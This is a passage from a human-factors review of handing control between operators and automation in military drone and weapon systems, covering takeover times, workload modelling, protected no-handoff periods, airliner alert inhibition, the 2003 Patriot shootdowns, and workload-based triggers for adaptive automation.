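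Driving studies mostly test warnings of a few seconds because road hazards appear at short range, whereas a drone's software can often predict a boundary minutes ahead. Nearly all the driving data come from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. Liang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds in 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, less than half the average in the combined studies.

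Military operators have some advantages over drivers. They train for handbacks, and drivers who could anticipate a request responded about half a second faster. But people recovered slowly from interruptions in the naval and submarine simulations, which is a reason not to rely on these advantages. Driving research is a good guide to the general pattern, in which slow responses are common and understanding takes longer than responding, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many seconds a weapon operator needs.

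### Extra workload around the switch

Charles Rowan, a US Army lieutenant colonel, studied control transfers for a doctorate at the Naval Postgraduate School. In the third study in Rowan (2023), *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation’s Unintended Consequences*, 40 people, 39 of them in the military, spent 20 minutes on a NASA simulation of a pilot's duties. They kept a target centred with a joystick, watched lights and dials, answered radio calls and balanced fuel between tanks. The tracking task switched between manual and automatic control after 5, 10 and 15 minutes.

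Participants rated their workload at 37% on average with automatic tracking and 51% without it. However, their pupils were larger after a switch than before it when Rowan compared the 5, 15 or 30 seconds on each side. Over 60 seconds on each side, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Rowan concluded that a switch adds to the workload of the task itself for up to about 30 seconds.

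The 30-second figure is rough. A sharp rise lasting ten seconds could lift the average for a 30-second window, and a weak rise lasting a minute could fail the test at 60 seconds. The comparison also combines switches to manual control with switches to automatic control, so it gives no separate figure for handbacks.

Self-rated workload is weaker evidence for the finding. Participants rated their workload every minute, with ratings timed to fall 30 seconds before and 30 seconds after each switch, and Rowan reports higher ratings around the switches. But the statistical tests for that period compare manual with automatic tracking, and busy stretches with quiet ones, so they show that participants noticed how hard the work was but don't isolate the effect of the switch.

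Measured performance did not change significantly in the 30 seconds after a switch. This is weak evidence that switching is safe, because the software recorded scores as five-second averages, which could hide a lapse of a second or two. The score also combined all four tasks, so good fuel management could mask poor tracking, and it gave some weight to earlier results. Participants averaged about 94 or 95 in every condition, which left little room for differences to show. The pupil data suggest that participants may also have kept their scores up by working harder for a while, which an operator already near capacity might not be able to do.

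Fifteen of the 40 participants did not immediately notice when automatic tracking began, despite six cues and extra training. Failing to notice a handback would be worse, because the operator might think the automation was still in control when nobody was. The allowance for a slow response therefore has to include the time the operator takes to notice the request.

Rowan also inferred that situation awareness falls around a switch, because participants who reported higher workload in post-session questionnaires tended to report lower awareness. The questionnaires covered the whole session, so they cannot show what happened during the 30 seconds of extra effort. Nor does that 30-second figure measure how long operators take to regain awareness.

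### Adding the handoff to a workload model

Designers can plan for the demands a switch places on the operator before they have a working system. IMPRINT, the US Army's Improved Performance Research Integration Tool, simulates a mission as a sequence of tasks. The modeller gives each task a demand score for each kind of effort it requires, such as seeing, listening, thinking or moving the hands. On the scale for thinking, for example, an automatic reaction scores 1.0 and a judgement that weighs several factors scores 6.8. As the simulation runs, IMPRINT estimates the operator's total workload at each moment, which rises when overlapping tasks compete for the same kind of effort.

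Rowan's first models of the 20-minute session had no entry for the switch, so they could not reproduce the extra workload. Rowan therefore added it as a separate 30-second task with a demand of 7.60. Other tasks in the model give a sense of scale:

| Task in the model | Demand |
|---|---|
| Automatic tracking | 1.67 |
| Hearing a radio call meant for someone else | 6.30 |
| The switch itself | 7.60 |
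| Watching lights and dials | 7.87 |
| Manual tracking | 11.30 |
| Answering a radio call | 16.87 |

For half a minute, then, the switch was like watching a second set of dials. The switches raised the predicted average workload for the whole session from about 29 by 1.07 to 2.28 points, depending on the order of the conditions. The increase is small because the switches took up only 90 seconds of the 20 minutes.

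Rowan estimated the 7.60 from IMPRINT's standard scores rather than measuring it. The experts who scored the other tasks had never experienced such switches. Handing back a drone that has been following a vehicle would probably demand more of the operator than handing back a joystick task, since the operator must also work out what has happened. A designer could still use the method by adding each handback to a mission model as a separate task, with a score and duration from trials. The model would then show where handbacks coincide with workload peaks.

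### The latest safe request time for aircraft 2

In the invented example, the operator must be in control of aircraft 2 at 180 seconds. The designer allows 30 seconds for the operator to respond, which is enough for 95% of responses in the invented trial above, and another 30 seconds for the operator to regain situation awareness. The latest safe time to request the handoff is therefore 180 − 30 − 30 = 120 seconds.

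The operator's own engagement runs from 60 to 130 seconds, so the last safe moment to ask, at 120 seconds, falls within it. The formula doesn't account for what the operator is doing at that time. The response times in the trial came from operators who were free to answer, and someone who is firing a weapon would take longer. If the operator ignores the request until 130 seconds, sending it at 120 doesn't help.

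Waiting until 130 seconds, when the engagement is over, leaves the operator 50 seconds, ten fewer than needed. To keep 30 seconds for regaining awareness, the operator would have to respond within 20. In the invented trial, 16% of responses took longer than 20 seconds and 5% took longer than 30. Waiting therefore roughly triples the chance that the operator takes control without understanding the situation.

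Relying on a predicted boundary time adds more risk. If the vehicle speeds up and aircraft 2 reaches the edge at 160 seconds, the latest safe request time moves to 100 seconds, and a request at 130 seconds leaves the operator only 30 seconds. If the designer makes the engagement a protected period, in which the system may not start a handoff, the system must request the handoff before the 60-second mark or the request will come too late.

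## Setting mission periods in which control does not change hands

Before the mission, a designer can set protected periods to prevent clashes like the one between the operator's engagement and the handback of aircraft 2. The designer lists critical events, such as take-off, weapon release or defence against an incoming missile, and specifies who has control during each one and which requests the system holds back. A list for a unit like the one in the example might look like this.

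| Event (invented entries) | Who holds control | Requests held back | Messages that still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off of an uncrewed aircraft | The software flies, and the operator can abort | Handbacks from other aircraft | A fault that makes it unsafe to leave the ground |
| Operator's weapon release | The operator | Handbacks from all supervised aircraft | Friendly troops or civilians near the target |
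| Defence against an incoming missile | The software launches decoys, and the operator can stop it | Everything unrelated to the missile | Signs that the "missile" is a friendly aircraft |

The exceptions need the most thought. A reasonable test is whether the message would lead the operator to stop or change the event. An operator would hold fire on learning that a friendly patrol had moved next to the target, but not on learning that a drone was about to reach its boundary.

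### Tactical events as triggers

In 1985, Michael Barnes and J. Grossman, writing about electronic warfare for the US Naval Weapons Center, suggested letting tactical events switch cockpit automation on. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a Navy review that Barnes co-wrote, calls this critical-event logic. Its example is a "pop-up" attack, in which a low-flying aircraft climbs shortly before it releases a weapon. If the attack begins, automation takes over all the defensive measures on the pilot's aircraft; otherwise, the pilot keeps control of them. The software needs no data on the pilot's workload, and planners can fit the rules to current tactics before each mission.

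Barnes and Grossman described three kinds of logic. Under emergency logic, the system acts without the pilot, for example when it detects a surface-to-air missile within a critical distance. Under executive logic, the system carries out the steps leading up to a decision and leaves the final choice to the pilot. Under automated display logic, the system takes over the less important displays so that the pilot can concentrate on the main task.

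All three use an event to start automation, whereas a protected period uses an event to block a handoff. A designer can combine the two. At the start of an attack, the software takes over the defensive measures, as the pilot agreed before the mission, and no other task changes hands until the attack is over.

The Navy's Aegis system, which warships use to track and shoot down aircraft and missiles, already worked in a similar way. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues describe a few rules, called doctrine, that the ship's commander sets for local conditions. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In automatic special mode, the system prepares a missile when an event occurs, such as an enemy aircraft coming within a set range, but the operator presses the fire button. In fully automated mode, which is for attacks that leave a person too little time to react, the system fires by itself.

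The commander makes some decisions before combat instead of during it. Planners kept the rules few so that they could understand the consequences, but Parasuraman and colleagues warned that the rules might still interact in unforeseen ways.

In the early 1990s the Navy ran a research programme on adaptive automation for fighter cockpits. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) divides adaptive systems into those that respond to critical events and those that respond to real-time measurements of the pilot. Morrison and two colleagues offered 13 provisional guidelines, mostly about which tasks to automate and for how long, but none covers which mission events to choose. The experiments on switching used fixed blocks of time, so they showed how people cope with a switch but did not test whether tactical events are good moments for one. Morrison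 acknowledged fundamental gaps in the research, including the work on systems that use both events and measurements of the pilot.

Later researchers kept critical events as one option among several. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* lists them among five kinds of trigger, alongside the operator's performance and physiology. *Adaptive automation and cue invocation* (Park, Trafton and colleagues, 2013) reports that a system using both critical events and the operator's eye movements improved performance. That result supports combining the two but does not show how well critical events work alone.

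### How airliners hold back alerts

Airliners are a precedent, although they suppress alerts rather than handoffs. During take-off an aircraft reaches a speed above which it may no longer have enough runway to stop. Above that speed, a caution light that startles the crew into braking can be more dangerous than the fault that triggered it. Crews had started to stop above that speed in 58% of 74 accidents and serious incidents up to 1990 in which airliners ran off the runway after an abandoned take-off.

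The Airbus A320's warning computer divides a flight into ten phases. According to the aviation website AviationHunt, it holds back some alerts in five of them and shows the pilots a memo while it does so.

| Phase | From | To | Memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Take-off power | 80 knots | T.O. INHIBIT |
| 4 | 80 knots | Lift-off | T.O. INHIBIT |
| 5 | Lift-off | 1,500 feet | T.O. INHIBIT |
| 7 | 800 feet on the way down | Touchdown | LDG INHIBIT |
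| 8 | Touchdown | 80 knots | LDG INHIBIT |

Older Boeing 757s and 767s silence alerts during takeoff for less time when the fault is more serious. For lesser faults, the lights and beeper stay off from 80 knots until the aircraft reaches 400 feet or 20 seconds have passed since the nose lifted. A pilot in the forum discussion *B737NG engine fire just below V1* quotes the Boeing 757 manual, under which the fire bell and master warning lights stay off only from the moment the pilot raises the nose until 400 feet or 20 seconds, whichever comes first. During that period a written message still appears on a screen, and if the fire is still burning at the end, the bell rings at once.

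A designer could copy features of these rules for handoffs. The time limit stops the silence from lasting indefinitely if the aircraft climbs slowly. The silence also ends early if the event does, so when a crew abandons take-off above 80 knots, the caution lights come back as the aircraft slows below 75 knots. Pilots can see from the A320's memo that an absence of alerts does not mean that nothing is wrong.

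Holding back an alert does not stop the change it would have reported. Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, describes an Airbus modification for when an aircraft detects several wrong airspeed readings. The flight computers immediately switch to a backup control mode with fewer automatic protections. Below 80 knots the crew get a light and a chime straight away, but above 80 knots they get no alert until 1,500 feet, so they may fly part of the take-off without having been alerted to the change. Airbus presumably judged the distraction to be the greater danger. A similar rule for handoffs could leave an operator unaware that they have control of an aircraft, so a protected period has to block the handoff as well as the alert.

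### What the certification guidance requires

*Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives manufacturers guidance on getting an airliner's alerts approved in the US. US regulations require a design that prevents alerts in phases of flight where they are inappropriate or unnecessary. The guidance recommends suppressing an alert if the crew could cause a hazard by responding to it or being distracted by it. Pilots may also suppress some alerts themselves, and the cockpit should clearly indicate this for as long as the suppression lasts. Some warnings, such as those for windshear or the ground ahead, are so urgent that the FAA wants them to have their own sound or spoken message and to come before all others.

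European guidance follows the same reasoning for automatic landings. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, accepts that a manufacturer may suppress some landing-system alerts from the "alert height" down. Above that height, the crew give up the approach if the landing system develops a fault. Below it, the system has enough backup to finish the landing and the crew normally continue, so an alert would no longer change what they should do.

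The FAA also expects manufacturers to document analyses and tests showing that delayed or suppressed alerts do not harm safety. Its guidance calls for trials with pilots of varied backgrounds, including trials of alert suppression during take-off and landing. This standard is demanding for handoffs, because delaying a handback both withholds information from the crew and leaves the machine doing a job it may be about to fail at. For every request that a protected period can delay, the designer should therefore show that the machine can carry on safely until the period ends. Aircraft 2 meets this requirement if the prediction holds, because it can follow the vehicle until 180 seconds and the engagement ends at 130 seconds.

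### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes two occasions in 2003 when it shot down friendly aircraft. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's later efforts to improve its operators' vigilance.

Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where the computer is more likely to misidentify what its radar detects. The Army's original guidance therefore told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War,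 when crews needed it against Iraqi ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Hawley argues that the Army came home overconfident and began to trust the automatic mode without question.

The first shootdown came on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq. Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile, and a Patriot unit shot it down, killing both crew members. The rules at the time allowed the unit to fire in self-defence. Commanders then seem to have wanted a second look before firing again, so units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

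On 2 April, interference between radars led the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who was responsible for several Patriot batteries, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant this as preparation, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile uses its own seeker to find the target as it gets close. With no ballistic missile there, it homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

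The system's behaviour depended on the operating mode and the launcher status together:

| Operating mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

In semi-automatic mode, the director's order would have prepared the system to fire while leaving the decision to people, as the director intended. In automatic mode, only standby kept the system from firing, so the change in readiness during the event silently transferred the authority to use force from people to the machine, although the crew had not decided to make that handoff.

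Hawley does not know whether the director was unaware of the operating mode or forgot it under pressure. Better training would help more with the first problem than with the second. An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand because it believed the director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight, since the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

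A protected period that only stopped the system from starting a handoff would not have prevented this shootdown, because a person started the handoff. The designer also has to list every crew action that changes who holds authority, including those that look like routine preparation. During an engagement, the system could block such an action or require the crew to confirm its effect. Alternatively, it could separate readiness from authority by always returning launchers from standby in semi-automatic mode until someone deliberately chooses another mode. Either change would delay the response to a real ballistic missile by a few seconds, which the crew may not have. The designer has to weigh that risk against the risk of another accidental engagement.

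After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that getting permission was often too slow for ballistic missiles, which in effect removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came. The Army later added supervision to its firing decisions and taught trainees how to question the computer's identifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

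### Where fixed periods fail

Operators may not be busy during a listed event. Automated display logic rests on the assumption that the pilot's workload always exceeds the limit when the event occurs, and Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues criticise event-based systems for ignoring how busy the pilot is. An operator may have little to do during a protected engagement because the target has turned away, then be overwhelmed ten minutes later by radio traffic that is not on the list. A period that suits a new operator may also be needlessly strict for an expert. Measuring workload during the mission can correct some of these errors but introduces others.

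Events can also overlap. If a missile approaches while the operator in the first table is releasing a weapon, one rule gives control to the operator and the other gives it to the software. The designer has to decide in advance which rule takes priority for every pair of events on the list. Three events make three pairs, but ten make 45, so it is practical to keep the list short. In the Patriot case, automatic mode and standby were each simple enough on their own, but the combination went wrong.

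If an engagement lasts four minutes instead of one, the system may hold back a request until it is too late to be useful. A time limit like the 20 seconds on the Boeing 757 prevents that, but it lets the request through while the operator is still busy. Several events in a row have the same effect, so the designer should check the longest plausible sequence as well as the typical length of each event.

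Long stretches without a handoff can also make people worse at monitoring the automation. In one of the experiments that Morrison summarises, participants monitored an automated task for 40 minutes, did it by hand for 10 and then monitored it for another 40. They noticed fewer of the automation's faults as the first monitoring period went on. After the manual period their performance returned to its starting level, then declined again at about the same rate. A protected period of a minute or two is far too short to cause this, but a mission plan that joins many of them might.

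The system also has to recognise the event. In March 2014, an A320 taking off from Philadelphia sounded "RETARD", a call that normally tells pilots to reduce thrust just before touchdown. According to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the first officer had corrected the runway in the flight computer but had not re-entered the take-off settings. The captain then responded incorrectly to an engine thrust alert, and the call began at 86 knots and kept sounding. The captain had never heard it during a take-off and did not know what it meant.

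The captain abandoned the take-off after the nose had lifted, when the aircraft was 10 knots too fast to stop safely. The aircraft bounced, struck its tail and lost its nose gear, but nobody died. The NTSB mainly blamed the captain's decision, but thought that the succession of alerts and the missing speed call-outs had probably made the captain more worried about the aircraft. A military system that relies on a crew's inputs to recognise a mission phase could similarly misidentify the phase, and so hold back a request that the operator needs or deliver one at the worst moment.

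Unlike airline crews, warship operators face enemies who may trigger their rules on purpose. An enemy who learns that operators receive no handback requests during missile defence could fire a cheap rocket or drone to start that period, then attack the uncrewed aircraft that would need their help. Repeated launches could prolong the period. In the Patriot case, accidental interference created a false missile, and an enemy might do the same deliberately with jamming or decoys. None of the work on event-based triggers described here tests this, so the size of the risk is unknown. Reasonable precautions include requiring two independent sensors to confirm an event, limiting how often a period can restart, and letting the operator end one by hand.

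### Placing the start and the end

The period without handoffs should be longer than the operator's critical action, which may last only seconds. People in the naval and submarine simulations were still slower for a while after an interruption, so answering a request just before an engagement can harm the engagement. A designer could allow for this by stopping requests perhaps 20 to 40 seconds beforehand, if the operator's other duties permit.

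If three aircraft each hold back a handoff request during a no-handoff period, all three requests may arrive when it ends and create a new workload peak. The FAA advises presenting the most urgent alarm first and sounding only one at a time, and the same approach would suit handoffs. The system should also check whether each request is still needed, since an aircraft may have turned round in the meantime.

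### Aircraft 2 and the protected engagement

In the invented example, the protected period runs from 60 to 130 seconds. The handoff takes 60 seconds, so to finish in time it must start at 0 seconds, when the software first predicts the need for it. If the prediction came five seconds later, the handoff would run into the engagement.

With an early handoff, the operator also has to fly the aircraft for the whole engagement. The operator would take control at 60 seconds, although nobody needs to be in control until 180 seconds. The protected period would have prevented a transfer during the engagement, but the added work of flying may be worse than an interruption, since manual control was far more demanding than automatic control in Rowan's workload model.

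The system can instead ask the operator for a decision at 0 seconds without transferring control. It could ask whether aircraft 2 should stop at the boundary if the vehicle crosses it, or whether the operator wants to seek permission to follow. Suppose the operator takes 20 seconds to read and answer the question.

| | Hand over control at 0 seconds | Ask for a decision at 0 seconds |
|---|---|---|
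| Operator occupied before the engagement (invented) | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Who flies aircraft 2 during the engagement | The operator | The software |
| Work left after 130 seconds | Continue flying | None if the answer was to stop; otherwise take control |

If the operator chooses to stop at the boundary, aircraft 2 can circle there by itself and the handback at 180 seconds is no longer needed. If the operator wants to follow the vehicle, the request for permission can go to headquarters at 20 seconds, leaving 160 seconds for a reply. The operator would still have to take control after the engagement, with 50 seconds instead of the planned 60, but would already know which aircraft was involved and why, and could tell it to stop at the boundary if the handoff was late.

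Asking early can also work when the prediction is wrong. If the vehicle speeds up and reaches the boundary at 160 seconds, "Stop at the boundary" is still a usable instruction. If the vehicle turns away, the system can discard the answer with little wasted effort, whereas an operator who had taken control early would have done the extra work for nothing. Both options interrupt the operator's preparations to fire, but a 20-second question leaves 40 seconds to return to them.

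Early answers can go out of date, as with the drone swarm and the scattered tanks, so the system should store each answer with the conditions it depends on and ask again if those conditions change. An outdated answer may lead to the loss of an unarmed aircraft, but an outdated answer about the use of force could kill the wrong people.

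## Estimating the operator's workload during the mission

Designers set protected periods before the mission, so these periods cannot reflect how busy the operator turns out to be. To account for that, the system needs to estimate workload during the mission. It can then take work away from a busy operator or hold a request until the operator has time for it. Designers have four main sources for this estimate.

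| Source | What the system measures | What makes it act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Errors, missed events, slow responses | The score falls below a set level | The score drops only once the operator is in trouble |
| Body signals | Pupils, heartbeat, skin, brain activity | The signal leaves the operator's usual range | Signals also change for reasons other than workload |
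| Model of the known tasks | Tasks in progress and tasks due soon | Predicted demand passes a set level | Unplanned events and differences between people |
| Task boundaries | The operator's actions on the controls | The operator finishes a step | The next boundary may come too late |

### Performance on the task

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested a trigger based on the operator's performance. Sixteen adults aged 18 to 28 each ran twelve simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified 20 targets from a drone's camera, dealt with seven stops by a ground robot and answered radio calls. They also had to press a key whenever an icon moved on the map, which happened eight times per mission.

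In the manual missions, participants did everything themselves. In the static missions, software identified targets from the halfway point to the end. In the adaptive missions, the software checked at the halfway point how many of the first four icon movements the participant had noticed, and switched on the same target recognition only if the participant had noticed fewer than 50%.

| Result | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
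|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Rated workload for the whole mission (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The paper reports a 54% gain in noticed movements from static to adaptive automation, but its own figures give about 35%. The difference between the two on the questions was not statistically significant.

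Target recognition clearly helped, but the evidence for the trigger is much weaker. The software switched on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, always at the halfway point, so people in those missions got the same help at the same time as in the static ones. The other four missions can't explain a gap of 15 percentage points, because even perfect scores in all four would have raised the average by less than 4 points. The gap may be due to chance or to some difference between the conditions that the paper does not describe.

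The trigger switched on so often because the 50% threshold was too high. In a preliminary experiment, average scores ranged from 9.4% to 43.8% depending on the condition, so few people were likely to reach it. A score based on only four events is also noisy. Someone who notices half of all movements on average has a 31% chance of noticing at most one of the four, and would then get help they did not need.

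Collecting those four events took two and a half minutes. In the invented example, the latest safe time to request the handoff of aircraft 2 would have passed by then. The experimenters also moved the icons themselves, so the software could detect exactly which changes each person missed. In a real mission, operators would have to confirm each change they noticed, which would add another task.

A low score does not always mean high workload, either. In the preliminary experiment, participants noticed 13.3% of movements while the ground robot's status bar was flashing for help, compared with 35.2% while they were working on the drone's targets. A flashing request can therefore lower the score by drawing the eye away. Rusnock (2013) points out in *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation* that people also perform badly when they have too little to do.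 A system that took work away whenever performance fell could therefore make a bored operator perform worse.

### Body signals

Body signals might show strain before performance drops, because people can keep performing well for a while by working harder. Besides pupil size, a system can measure heart rhythm and how well the skin conducts electricity, which increases with sweat. Sensors on the head can record the brain's electrical activity or the oxygen in its blood. The system averages a signal over several seconds and compares the result with a usual range.

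That range should be fitted to the individual operator. Rusnock cites an experiment by Wilson and Russell (2007) on a simulated drone task. Help triggered by physiological signals improved performance by 50% when the researchers fitted the trigger to each person, and by 35% when they used the group average.

One signal can indicate that strain has ended while another indicates that it hasn't. In another study that Rusnock cites, heart rate recovered during eight-minute rests but blood pressure did not. A system that monitored only heart rate might therefore return a task to the operator too soon.

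*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad et al., 2026) also raises doubt about whether the operator's state matters as much as the situation the machine hands over. The study tested 38 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself until a hazard led it to ask the driver to take control. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped or a crashed vehicle blocking a lane. Until the request, drivers had no extra task, held a conversation or did a demanding memory task.

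Counting from their first action on the controls, drivers took about 15 seconds to get past the pedestrian and about 6.5 seconds less to get past the crashed vehicle. The extra tasks changed these times by less than half a second, which was not statistically significant. Heart rhythm did not differ reliably between conditions in the main analysis. Drivers rated the memory task as less demanding than doing nothing, and in some conditions with an extra task they had less oxygen in the blood at the front of the brain. Researchers expect harder work to have the opposite effects.

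Drivers also had fewer bursts of skin activity during the extra tasks, but the number per minute did not change reliably. The count may have been lower only because those periods were shorter.

Azimi and colleagues suggest that either monitoring a machine for failures is demanding in itself, or drivers neglected the extra task because they expected a request to take over. Either explanation would be a problem for a workload trigger, because an operator with nothing to do might already be under strain, and one who looked busy might be ready to take over.

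The study is a limited test of readiness. The pedestrian always came before the crash, so practice may explain some of the difference between them. Timing began at the driver's first action, so it excluded how long the driver took to respond. The researchers compared average signals between conditions but did not test whether one driver's signals predicted how well that driver took over. Data losses included unusable brain recordings from nine drivers and missing wrist-sensor data from four.

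Even so, the results give designers a reason to base the notice for a handback first on the situation. An operator needs different amounts of notice to take over an aircraft circling an empty field and one following a car through traffic, regardless of pupil size. Azimi and colleagues recommend both earlier requests for moving hazards and closer monitoring of drivers' physiological signals, but their data support the earlier requests better.

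### A model of the known tasks

Software can also calculate workload from what the operator has to do, as IMPRINT does for systems still in design. A live version would read the mission plan and the current state of the equipment, including unanswered messages, weapon status and the requests the aircraft are likely to make. It would then add up the demands for the next few minutes and act if the total passed a set level.

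Rusnock used data from an earlier experiment to simulate an operator who watched a map for changes and looked for threats in a ground robot's video. The simulation's workload scores agreed closely with the participants' own ratings and predicted workload better than many of the physiological measures did.

A workload model is useful because it can predict a peak before it starts. However, it usually treats all operators alike, so it does not account for an operator being tired or new to the job. It also leaves out anything that is not on its task list, such as an argument over the radio about who is responsible for a target. Live measurements can correct some of these errors. If an operator is answering messages much more slowly than the model predicts, the system can raise its workload estimate for the tasks ahead.

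### Detecting task boundaries

Software that detects task boundaries looks for the moments between steps and does not measure workload. In the desk experiments, researchers picked out these moments by hand. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes software that finds them automatically during ordinary computer work.

An application with something to tell the user sends a request to Oasis and specifies what size of boundary to wait for. Oasis follows the user's actions, and its statistical models judge when a boundary occurs. Oasis then signals the application to show its notification. The sizes are easiest to see in a programmer's work:

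- **Coarse:** leaving the program code to use a media player.
- **Medium:** moving from one file of code to another in the same project.
- **Fine:** changing from writing code to testing it.

Oasis can detect coarse boundaries in any application from events that the operating system records. To detect finer boundaries, developers have to write an add-on for each application. They can also train new models on recorded sessions where people have marked the boundaries.

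Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, report two studies of this approach, which they also published in 2008. In the first, the models detected boundaries reasonably well in new tasks but distinguished their sizes poorly. In the second, notifications held until a boundary caused less frustration and faster reactions than those shown immediately. The right boundary size depended on the notification's content.

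Software that mistakes the end of a small step for the end of a whole task is a minor nuisance at a desk, but in combat it could interrupt an operator who is about to fire. A weapon system can avoid some of these mistakes because it directly records large events, such as a missile launch or the loss of a target. It has less evidence when the operator is thinking or talking, because a pause at the controls looks much the same whether the person is free or concentrating hard. A handback also has a deadline, whereas desk notifications can usually wait for a suitable boundary.

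### Thresholds that do not flip back and forth

Performance scores, body signals and task models all produce a number, and the designer has to choose the threshold at which the system acts. A small change to that threshold can have no effect or a large one. In Rusnock's simulation, software took over the map task when the operator's workload reached a threshold. Average workload barely changed as the threshold rose from 10 to 24 or from 25 to 40, but it jumped between 24 and 25. This is probably because the operator's tasks could overlap in only a few ways, so total workload could take only certain values. Designers should therefore test thresholds around the totals that real combinations of tasks produce.

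Using the same workload threshold to switch automation on and off can make control flip back and forth. Suppose software takes over a task when workload reaches 24. Workload then falls to 15, so the software returns the task, which pushes workload back up to 24. Each return burdens the operator with another handoff, and Rusnock warns that operators may become confused and stop trusting the system.

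One remedy is to use separate levels for switching the automation on and off. Rusnock cites an experiment by Clamann and colleagues (2002) in which automation came on when performance was one standard deviation below a set average and went off only when it was one standard deviation above. Another remedy is to keep the automation on for a minimum time before checking whether to return the task to the operator. Rusnock tried both in the simulation, always switching the automation on at 24. The averages below are taken across the simulation's six combinations of task and difficulty.

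| Rule for returning the map task | Average workload |
|---|---|
| No automation | 14.5 |
| Return it when workload falls below 24 | 12.1 |
| Return it when workload falls below 10 | 11.9 |
| Return it when workload falls below 5 | 10.1 |
| Keep it for at least 1 second, then return it below 24 | 9.7 |
| Keep it for at least 5 seconds, then return it below 24 | 7.5 |
| Keep it for at least 10 seconds, then return it below 24 | 6.9 |
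| Keep it for at least 30 seconds, then return it below 24 | 5.7 |

Minimum times reduced workload more than lower switch-off levels did, and most of the reduction came within 10 seconds. But the longer the software kept control of the map, the less the simulated operator watched it, so situation awareness fell.

No people took part in these comparisons. The simulation also didn't count switching as extra work for the operator, whereas Rowan's pupil data suggest that a switch adds effort for up to about 30 seconds. Rapid switching is therefore probably worse than it appears in the table, and a minimum of only a few seconds between switches may be too short for a real operator.

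The same precautions apply when the system holds back requests. It can start holding them when workload reaches a high threshold and release them only after workload has fallen to a clearly lower level.

### How far ahead the estimate must reach

Live measurements are always somewhat out of date because the software has to collect several seconds of data and may then wait longer to confirm that a change is real. If it averages pupil size over 20 seconds and then waits another 10, it may react as much as 30 seconds after a workload peak begins.

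The handoff then takes time as well. If the operator needs 60 seconds' notice, the system has to know what the operator will be doing throughout those 60 seconds. A model that looks 5 seconds ahead can correctly report that the operator is free, and the operator may start firing 10 seconds later with the handoff barely under way. The forecast therefore has to satisfy this condition:

**length of forecast > notice needed + delay in the estimate**

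With 60 seconds' notice and a 30-second delay, the forecast must extend more than 90 seconds beyond the latest data. If the system also has to judge whether a later request would be better, the forecast must cover the possible wait too.

Performance scores and body signals reflect the operator's recent workload. Forecasting from them assumes that the next minute will resemble the last one, which is wrong whenever a sudden event starts a peak. Only the mission plan and the model of known tasks can give a minute or more of warning, and only for expected events. Live measurements are better for checking whether the forecast has come true.

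### Checking that the timing helped

If operators do better with adaptive automation than without it, it may simply be because they have less to do. A yoked comparison tests whether the timing itself matters. The researchers record when the automation switches on and off for one operator, then give a second operator the same schedule, regardless of the second operator's state. Both get the same amount of help, so any advantage for the first operator comes from matching the help to that person's needs.

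There is little evidence of this kind. Rusnock describes a 2006 experiment by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues that compared an adaptive group, a yoked group and operators who chose for themselves when to use automation. Those operators chose the automated mode only 7% of the time on average. The adaptive and yoked groups both performed better and reported lower workload. Rusnock reports no advantage for the adaptive group over the yoked one, so the result supports relieving the operator of the choice but doesn't support any particular timing.

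Wilson and Russell (2004) compared adaptive automation with automation at random times. Adaptive automation improved performance when the task was hard, but did no better than manual control or random timing when the task was easy. In the experiment with military air traffic controllers, the timing that helped was based on the amount of traffic, not the controller's condition, which suggests that a simple measure of demand may be enough.

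Yoked comparisons can mislead if both operators fly the same mission. Their workload will peak at the same events, so a schedule taken from one will suit the other fairly well and the two groups will have similar results. To separate the effect of live measurement from that of mission timing, researchers can change the order of events for the yoked operator and add a third group whose automation follows the mission plan alone. If live measurement does no better than the plan, the designer can leave out the sensors.

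For handbacks, the researchers would pair operators. One would receive requests when the system judged that operator free, and the other would receive the same number at times taken from the first operator's session. Both would need the same amount of notice, because more notice alone may improve performance.

### Workload around the request from aircraft 2

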